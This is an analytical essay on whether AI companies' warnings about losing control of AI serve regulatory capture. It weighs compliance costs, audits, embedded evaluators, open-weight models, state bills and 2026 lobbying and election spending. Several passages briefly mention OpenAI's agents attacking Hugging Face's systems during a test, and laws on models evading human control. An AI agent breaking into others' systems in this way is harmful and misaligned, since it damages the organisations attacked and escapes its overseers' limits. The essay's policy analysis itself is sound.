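A warning can help someone capture a rule only if it reaches officials and changes what they do. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews held in early 2024 with policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, the experts said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and remedies that officials consider. Advocacy, such as private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. The companies' status as technical experts and their influence on the media came up in 7 each.

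Loss-of-control warnings could work through most of these channels, but agenda-setting fits best. One expert thought that voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, essentially set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's recent behaviour partly matches this. It agreed to accept embedded evaluators, then asked for a law that would make its rivals do the same. But the waiting period it wants in the law is several times longer than the one it is trying out, so Anthropic would have to catch up too.

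Most of the experts were more worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all. Some executives used their technical status to oppose regulation, telling politicians that people who really understood AI were not afraid of it. Only three experts discussed using AI policy against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that developers weren't trying to build legal barriers because they had yet to make AI a commercial success, though AI is now commercially successful. The other thought such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That argument still holds for companies that want to build a frontier model from scratch, but not for the many firms that adapt existing models cheaply.

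Later research also suggests that companies more often try to avoid rules than to obtain them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly because of the risk of capture, but concedes that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for protective regulation in recent decades. AI could be an exception. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials depend on those firms for expertise.

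### What a fixed cost does to firms of different sizes

Suppose a law requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to spend $20 million a year on audits, a compliance team and secure offices for evaluators. The figure is invented, but any fixed cost produces the same pattern. The last column shows the effect of replacing this fixed cost with a levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue, which the government would use to pay for the same work.

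| Annual revenue | $20 million as a share of revenue | With an exemption below $500 million | With a 0.1% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% | $60 million |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% | $600,000 |
| $50 million | 40% | nothing | $50,000 |

The largest firm is a little smaller than Anthropic, based on Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026, and the cost would barely affect it. The smallest would probably have to close. An exemption would keep the smallest firm open but wouldn't help the middle firm, which would still pay a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. If Anthropic wanted to keep out serious competitors, it would worry more about the middle firm than the smallest, so it could support the exemption and lose little by it.

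The exemption can also discourage firms from growing past the revenue limit. A firm whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in sales but must spend $20 million on compliance. It might hold back its growth, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance team.

The levy avoids both problems. It would raise about $60.7 million from the three firms, enough for three $20 million programmes, and the largest firm would pay almost all of it. The small firms would still lose staff time to the auditors. But a large company that wants safety and does not want to burden its competitors ought to accept some arrangement like this, so its reaction would give some indication of its motives.

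Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded laboratory can train a frontier model before it has sold anything. A threshold based on training spending would cover that laboratory, but not a developer who found a much cheaper way to build an equally dangerous model, so regulators would have to revise it as methods improved.

### Licences, audits, evaluators and delays

Licensing is the AI rule most like the airline regulation Stigler described. If a developer needs permission to train or sell a powerful model, companies with approved models can go on selling them while newcomers wait. Amodei asks for a power to block dangerous models. This is milder than a general licence, but it could work like one if developers had to wait for an official's decision each time. A fair version would set deadlines for the regulator and apply the same tests to models already on sale.

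Audits have a fixed cost, and it also matters who writes the standard. An audit based on documents Anthropic already produces, for example, would be cheap for Anthropic. Mowshowitz observes that the company wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's frontier AI law and keeps a separate policy that it actually follows. If companies respond to audits in the same way, small firms will pay for paperwork that does not make anyone safer.

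Embedded evaluators are more awkward for the leading companies, which have the most valuable secrets to protect. A start-up with twenty employees would also struggle to host a permanent evaluator, but it could be exempt, whereas exempting Anthropic or OpenAI would defeat the purpose.

Delaying releases hurts the leading AI companies most. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, explained in June that a frontier model earns back much of its training cost in the few months after release, before competitors match it and margins shrink. A company that loses two months out of six could lose a third of that income. If the delay applied to all its competitors, it would lose less, because everyone's six months would start later. American law can't guarantee that every competitor is delayed. As Axios pointed out in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), American laboratories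 could be officially slowed down while their Chinese rivals were not.

Amodei's proposed waiting period applies to work on the next model, not to releases, so it would slow the leading company while leaving a follower with an older model free to catch up. Asking for this rule would be a poor way for a company to protect itself from rivals.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer gives up control of the model when it does this, and no amount of money can restore that control.

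| Duty | A company that runs its own model | A developer that has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Can do it | Can do it |
| Watch for misuse | Can monitor its users | Cannot see what people do on their own computers |
| Keep safeguards in place | Can, though users sometimes get round them | Cannot stop users from removing them |
| Correct a fault | Can update the model for everyone | Can publish a new version, but old copies remain |
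| Withdraw the model | Can switch it off | Cannot recall the copies |

Audits, evaluators and waiting periods before release are therefore compatible with open weights. But a law requiring every developer of a powerful model to be able to withdraw it would ban powerful open-weight models, even if nobody intended that. Developers of those models could not comply even with a government grant or a longer deadline.

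Such a ban would be worth a great deal to the companies that sell access to their models. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) describes the leading models as near-commodities, and says that open-source and Chinese competitors are only a few months behind and give away what Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Open-weight models threaten these companies as margarine threatened butter producers in Stigler's example. The suspicion of capture is therefore stronger for a ban than for audits or delays, where the leading companies would bear much of the cost.

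The main safety argument against publishing a dangerous model is also that it can't be recalled. If a company discovers after release that a model it hosts helps people build weapons, it can switch the model off, but the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that users can download and strip of most of their guardrails. So a developer's inability to meet a duty doesn't show that the duty is unreasonable. It may be a reason to test the model harder before publication, which the developer can do.

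### The charge from Ng, LeCun and Sacks

The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun focus on the open-weight problem when they make this accusation. Ng, a founder of Google's deep-learning team, said in 2023 that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. His 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, accuses companies that train large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors, including developers of open-weight models. He also mentions people who would profit by selling compliance services. But Ng admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

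In October 2023, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He feared that a few companies would control AI. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign, he said that people were frightening the public with dubious studies to regulate open models out of existence.

The accusers have interests too. Meta was giving away its Llama models when LeCun made his first accusation, and Ng says he strongly supports open source. Wei and colleagues list LeCun's 2023 statement among several accusations of capture that appear to serve the accuser's interests. If a financial interest were enough to refute a warning, it would also refute these accusations.

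David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, is more concerned with start-ups. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack perplexing and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Miller (2026) makes a complaint similar to Sacks's in *Anthropic Armageddon* and adds that the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from small developers than from established laboratories.

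Sacks's latest version of the argument, from around 1 December 2026, responds to Amodei's plan for legislation and is more precise. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly when they sell a single family of models, but "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now make for themselves. His arithmetic is right, as the table of fixed costs shows. A hospital with ten specialised models could not pay for ten full audits. But Amodei's principles are for frontier companies, so they would affect the hospital only if Congress defined the regulated models too broadly.

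Sacks combines this argument with a warning about Chinese competition that fits it badly. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that in July, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, he warned that America would lose the AI race if it restrained itself. In a separate statement to Axios, he warned against controls driven by fear and by companies seeking regulatory capture. But if an American law held back Anthropic and left Chinese models freely available, Anthropic's customers could switch to those models, and by Salop and Scheffman's reasoning Anthropic would gain little or lose money. To profit from capture, Anthropic would also need Washington to keep the Chinese models out.

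### When a rule that helps incumbents is still justified

Amodei defended Anthropic's approach to regulation in August, in reply to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level, or apply only to the most advanced models. Amodei also said he wanted to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their specific risks. His reply answers the complaint about start-ups better than the one about open weights, because it doesn't settle whether the developer of a powerful open-weight model would have to guarantee something it can't deliver.

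The replies to the charge of capture also weaken each other. A high threshold protects small firms, but it would also exempt small downloadable models, which safety advocates say can be dangerous. If legislators lower the threshold to cover those models, Sacks's objection about fixed costs becomes stronger. Legislators could instead base duties on what a model can do and have the government pay for testing small developers' models, though somebody would still have to run cheap preliminary tests to identify which models needed a full examination.

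Even a rule that reduces competition may be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's reassessment of Stigler, which gives drug regulation as an example. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can bear the cost more easily than small innovators, but the requirement may still do more good than harm. Peltzman also says the American banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to leave the business. Amodei's embedded evaluators could have a similar effect, since he models them on bank supervision.

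Kahn makes the same argument with restaurants. Big chains probably find it easier to comply with food-safety rules than family businesses do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison makes the case for AI regulation look a little stronger than it is, because a city that loses fifty restaurants has plenty left, while only a handful of companies build frontier models and the loss of one or two would matter a lot. Legislators would have to weigh that loss against the harm the rule prevents. A rule that drives out even one good competitor may do more harm than good if loss of control is a remote possibility, but if the danger is as great as Amodei says, the same rule could prevent far more harm than it causes, even if Anthropic also made money from it.

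## What the companies supported and opposed in legislation

Congress has enacted none of the requests that Amodei and Altman made in late 2026, so those requests have placed little burden on their companies so far. But the companies have supported and opposed bills since 2023, and their lobbying is a better test of the charge of regulatory capture than their essays.

### What each motive would lead a company to do

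A company trying to capture regulation would support expensive rules that hurt its rivals and oppose rules that restricted its own work, while one that sincerely feared loss of control would support binding rules even when they slowed it down or cost it money.

Much of what companies do fits both motives. A sincere company and one seeking regulatory capture might both endorse a law that requires what they already do, prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, or support a bill once its passage was certain. Opposition is ambiguous too, since a sincere company may think a particular bill is badly drafted. A company that fights every rule, including those that would hurt its rivals more, is behaving like most businesses rather than seeking regulatory capture.

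A company's position is most informative when the outcome is still open and it backs a rule that would cost it more than its rivals. It is also informative when a company asks for a rule in general terms and then fights it once it is drafted.

### Altman in Washington, OpenAI in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and revoke licences when necessary. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits, and said the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers.

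A month later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act. In a paper it gave them in September 2022, the company argued that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, though customers might use it in high-risk ways. The Act imposes heavy testing and documentation duties on high-risk systems, and OpenAI wanted those duties to fall on the businesses that used its model in risky ways.

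The two episodes are compatible, though critics often cite them together as proof of hypocrisy. GPT-3 was a text generator that nobody expected to escape human control, while Altman wanted licences for much more capable systems. His testimony is harder to reconcile with what he told another Senate committee in May 2025, that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. OpenAI would have kept asking for licences if it had wanted them as a barrier against newcomers, or if it had still thought them necessary for safety. The most likely explanation is that Washington had lost interest in regulation and OpenAI saw no reason to revive it.

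### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was the first serious American attempt to impose binding rules on frontier developers. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the models they controlled, hire outside auditors every year and report serious incidents. The state could have sued a company that broke the rules.

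The journalist Garrison Lovely writes in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* that Google, OpenAI and Meta all strongly opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against the bill. Anthropic first asked legislators to remove a proposed new regulator and the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. After they accepted many of its requests, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

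OpenAI's opposition to the bill is evidence against both motives. The bill would have burdened Meta, whose free models competed with OpenAI's, so OpenAI had reason to support it if it wanted to raise its rivals' costs. If it feared loss of control, it should have welcomed at least the audits, which Altman had requested the year before. Anthropic's record is more favourable but mixed, because the company weakened the bill before leaning towards supporting it. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were still too vague to legislate for in 2023 and 2024, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. That argument is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic's interests, since the company would have had to do the paperwork.

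SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is much milder. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), it applies to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades human control, and describe how they protect their models from theft. They generally have 15 days to report an incident that caused harm, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

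Anthropic endorsed the bill before its final passage, but OpenAI lobbied against it. A month before the final votes, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed an alternative in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and was already working with the federal testing centre, so under his proposal it could have met the state's requirements without doing anything more. Lehane also wanted exemptions for small developers and warned that Chinese companies would benefit if state rules burdened American ones. Sacks now uses nearly the same arguments against Amodei. OpenAI was trying to avoid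 regulation rather than capture it, since it asked the state to spare its small competitors as well as itself.

In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and testing and to strengthen their cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller developers, but that they might be needed anyway.

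The revenue threshold weakens Kimura's first point because it spares start-ups, though companies just above it could suffer. OpenAI said its new safeguards took substantial engineering work and caused great cost and delay. It has already paid for much of this, while a rival without such safeguards would still have to. The request is therefore consistent with both motives, and with a third, the wish to look responsible after an embarrassing accident.

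### New York and the attempts to override the states

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed an amended version that December. The original would have required outside audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the audit clause was removed during months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence. Amodei lists RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, and Lehane says OpenAI has supported it too. But in June 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark said the bill was too broad and that the company had no official position on it. The companies' support is therefore better evidence of their views on the weaker law than of their views on the audits.

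*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that elsewhere, too, the strictest bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

Other companies tried to stop the states from legislating. In March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for suggestions on AI policy, Google said that federal law should override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI also asked for relief from state laws. According to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, Google also said developers should not be responsible for their customers' misuse. Anthropic said that companies should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical risks to national security.

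In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Financial Times reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were lobbying for the ban. Amodei opposed it publicly, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump issued an executive order to combat state regulation of AI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) treats the order as part of a policy that puts dominance over China first.

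In 2026 supporters of a federal override of state AI laws began to offer federal rules in return. Companies wanted to comply with one transparency rule instead of several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft that combined transparency and audits with an override, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in those areas, according to MLex (2026). By September it had not advanced.

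A company can truthfully say that it supports binding national rules even if those rules would reduce what it has to do. This would happen if, for example, a state required yearly audits and a new federal law overrode that requirement and asked only for a published safety plan. Amodei's position avoids this problem because he wants states to remain free to go further "in most areas", as Mowshowitz quotes him. The exceptions could matter, but his position exposes Anthropic to more regulation than an override would.

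### Audits in Illinois and California

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. It takes effect in January 2027, but developers are not required to publish a safety framework or submit to annual audits until 2028.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315. Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, arguing that there were no certified auditors or settled standards yet. Google and Meta belong to NetChoice and the CCIA. Members don't always share their trade group's position, but groups that represent large companies would probably have welcomed the bill if it had clearly favored those companies.

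OpenAI's support surprised people who had followed its earlier lobbying. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a critic of the company, calls himself pleasantly surprised in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026). The article links the change to a strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, he was lobbying state by state for similar laws that could become a national standard.

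The audits are modest, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out. An auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate or how dangerous the model is. A company that has promised only that it "may" consult outside experts can hardly fail an audit on that point. By endorsing SB 315, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore accepted some burden, but probably a small one.

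California followed in September with two laws that set up AI auditing but do not yet require anyone to be audited. SB 813 creates a system for approving independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Anthropic and OpenAI backed both laws, but the software industry association BSA said California was acting before the standards existed.

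OpenAI endorsed both bills on 9 September, only after they had passed the legislature, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). MLex reported the next day that Newsom had approved them. Lehane admits that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills on his list, and says it reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. By then the company could no longer weaken the text, but it also risked little by endorsing it.

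In the same post Lehane called for mandatory national rules and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He wanted common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. Companies would have to notify an organisation promptly if their models broke into its systems. This duty would have applied to OpenAI in July. He would limit the rules to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt start-ups, and he warned against using safety rules to restrict open-weight models.

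A company that mainly wanted to burden small rivals would not propose this. But the proposal falls short of a commitment, because Lehane says OpenAI expects to support a federal bill that raises safety standards but does not name one. He also doesn't say whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, and that could determine how much the proposal would cost the company.

### Who chooses the auditor

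A company can support audits and still keep much of its freedom if it chooses the auditor and decides what the auditor examines. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, has said that companies want to choose both their auditors and the criteria. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), he calls transparency "quite poor overall right now". Evaluators told NPR that no common rules govern how they work with companies or what their reports must include.

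The companies' choices of evaluators in autumn 2026 partly support his view. Anthropic chose Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, although Faculty is part of the consulting firm Accenture, which has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz considers these partners credible but says the terms they work under fall short of Altman's promise. Stosz is head of governance at Transluce, but he spoke to NPR before OpenAI signed its agreement with Transluce in November.

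Money and access give the companies leverage even over honest evaluators. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological dangers, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine Astra, the company's latest model, but it got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary.

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people with knowledge of the talks, who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish. It kept a right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI denied seeking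 approval of full texts but said it redacts confidential information.

Apollo's terms show how such a compromise works. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers, who would then at least know that something was missing.

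Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks a system of independent audits will favour lenient auditors. He compares it to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their loan packages and could go to a competitor if one agency refused the top rating. Suppose each auditor has an 80 per cent chance of rejecting an inadequate safety plan, independently of the others. A company that can approach only one auditor has a 20 per cent chance of getting the plan approved. If it can try five, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

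A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on the companies, but California hasn't gone that far. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, sees a possible conflict of interest in the contracts between evaluators and the companies they assess. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on whether to make embedded evaluators compulsory and what should count as an adequate audit. If Anthropic and OpenAI accepted auditors they had not chosen, that would be stronger evidence of sincerity than their support for either Californian law.

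### The positions side by side

The table shows each company's position separately. A dash means that accounts of the fight do not mention the company taking a side of its own.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Venture investors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Sought changes, then leaned in favour | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Andreessen Horowitz opposed | Vetoed |
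| SB 53, California (2025) | Supported | Lobbied against, later asked for a stricter version | — | — | — | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Supported the final version | Says it has supported it | — | — | Funded a campaign against its author | Law, without the audits |
| Federal override of state laws (2025) | Opposed the ten-year ban | Asked for relief from state laws | In favour | Reportedly lobbied for the ban | In favour | Senate removed the ban |
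| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Supported | Supported | Its trade groups opposed | Its trade groups opposed | — | Law |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (2026) | Supported | Supported late | — | — | — | Law |

At the end of 2024, Lovely used the earlier part of this record to argue that the industry had not invented the danger. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms. He reasoned that their leaders should have been spreading talk of extinction if it served their interests, but Elon Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm who said explicitly that AI might destroy humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. According to a book Lovely cites, Zuckerberg had tried in 2014 to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings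 because he didn't want legislators to think that companies like Zuckerberg's would harm the world.

This is strong evidence against a common plot, but it doesn't rule out a strategy that suits one company and not another. Nvidia sells to every AI developer and loses business if governments slow them all down, while Anthropic could gain customers from fear of losing control of AI. Lovely's argument therefore refutes the claim that "Big Tech" is behind the warnings, but it doesn't establish Anthropic's and OpenAI's motives.

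Lovely also noticed that Altman and Amodei sounded more cheerful as their companies grew, and thought fear of regulation was one cause. The trend has since reversed, and both men gave some of their starkest warnings in 2026, when their companies were larger than ever and regulation was more likely. By Lovely's explanation, they should have stayed silent, so something else must have changed their behaviour, perhaps the summer's incidents or a judgement that rules were coming anyway.

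### Money in the 2026 elections

The split was widest in the congressional elections of November 2026, when people from rival AI companies paid for opposing campaigns. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal regulation, started in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports the network's claim that it raised $125 million by the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in 2025.

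Public First, which favours stricter rules, began a few months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Meta set up its own committees in 2025 to influence state elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. The most expensive race was that of Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and lost his primary for a seat in Congress in June. Sledge puts the networks' spending on it at $21.3 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives a slightly higher total, with $15 million from Public First for Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future against him.

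In September, Lehane named the RAISE Act among the laws that OpenAI has supported, but three months earlier a group partly funded by OpenAI's president, Brockman, had spent $8 million to defeat the man who wrote it. Brockman gave the money personally, and his donations do not commit OpenAI to a position. OpenAI's employees still objected strongly, and Brockman withdrew from a planned second gift of $25 million.

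| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The success rates are a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and by Sledge's count only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that most of the money that cryptocurrency and AI committees spent on competitive races went to losers. Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida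 and then publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

Anthropic donated to the side that wants stricter regulation of frontier companies, including Anthropic itself. The donations can still be read cynically, since a company known for safety may profit from rules that make safety compulsory. The investors who accuse it of regulatory capture funded the side that wants fewer rules, and they own shares in companies the rules would affect.

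## Whether warnings draw attention away from present harms

The state bills that divided the companies dealt mostly with catastrophes. They would do little for an illustrator whose pictures ended up in a training set, or for a job applicant rejected by a biased program. Some critics blame the warnings for this. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Lennard (2026) complained in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI in war, while technology executives become extremely rich.

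Warnings could distract from present harms even if everyone who gives them is sincere, and others make the complaint without accusing anyone of doing it on purpose. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who thinks people should obviously worry about the apocalypse. But he fears that a panic about extinction will leave no room for other questions, such as how to encourage employers to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse, though he was glad that Coxon's warning revealed what people inside the companies think.

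### The reply to the pause letter

The complaint became prominent in March 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the paper, objected that the letter dealt with none of the harms already under way. In a reply published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru had founded, they listed the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

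They also objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds", because it shifts responsibility from the company to the machine. This objection is separate from the one about attention, and it still matters. If people describe the attack on Hugging Face as something rogue agents did, they may forget that OpenAI built the agents and ran the test. Amodei's plan partly meets the objection, since it would keep companies liable for negligence.

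Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell, who was then working at Hugging Face, as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The attack on the company three years later makes it harder to call the digital minds "imaginary", as the reply did, or to separate present harms from future ones, but it didn't end the other harms.

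The four authors wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and answer for their products' output. They agreed with the letter about watermarks, which help people recognise synthetic media. So even in 2023 the two sides disagreed mainly about priorities and shared at least one remedy.

### The argument, premise by premise

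Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument from articles and interviews. They use "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction, which is narrower than loss of control. In slightly shortened form, the argument runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects.
   - (a) It increases hype and investment.
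   - (b) Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation.
   - (c) AI companies direct public discussion towards future risks.
   - (d) Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but readers can check most of their evidence.

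Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than the warnings, since it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. They add that money for AI can also pay for work on its present problems. That is true of research on bias, but the problems of people who live next to a new data centre grow with the investment, whether or not anyone is talking about extinction.

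Executives are prominent in warning about extinction from AI, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that wealthy industries are usually prominent in any debate they join. Academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 extinction statement. The claim that executives prefer self-regulation has become less accurate since then, because Anthropic's Dario Amodei now wants compulsory rules. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the extinction story one that the AI industry has imposed. The industry has certainly spread it, but the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about self-improving machines in the 1960s, decades before today's AI companies existed.

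Swoboda and colleagues see little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline in 2024. They also cite a complaint that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Such a policy would make little sense for a company that wanted people to talk about danger.

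These are isolated episodes, and the requests made in 2026 are better evidence for the critics. Amodei's June list of dangers to test for and his November principles both omit discrimination, surveillance and copyright. Job loss appears in his January essay, but not among the things a regulator would test for. If Congress took its agenda from Anthropic alone, it would leave out most of what Gebru and her colleagues care about.

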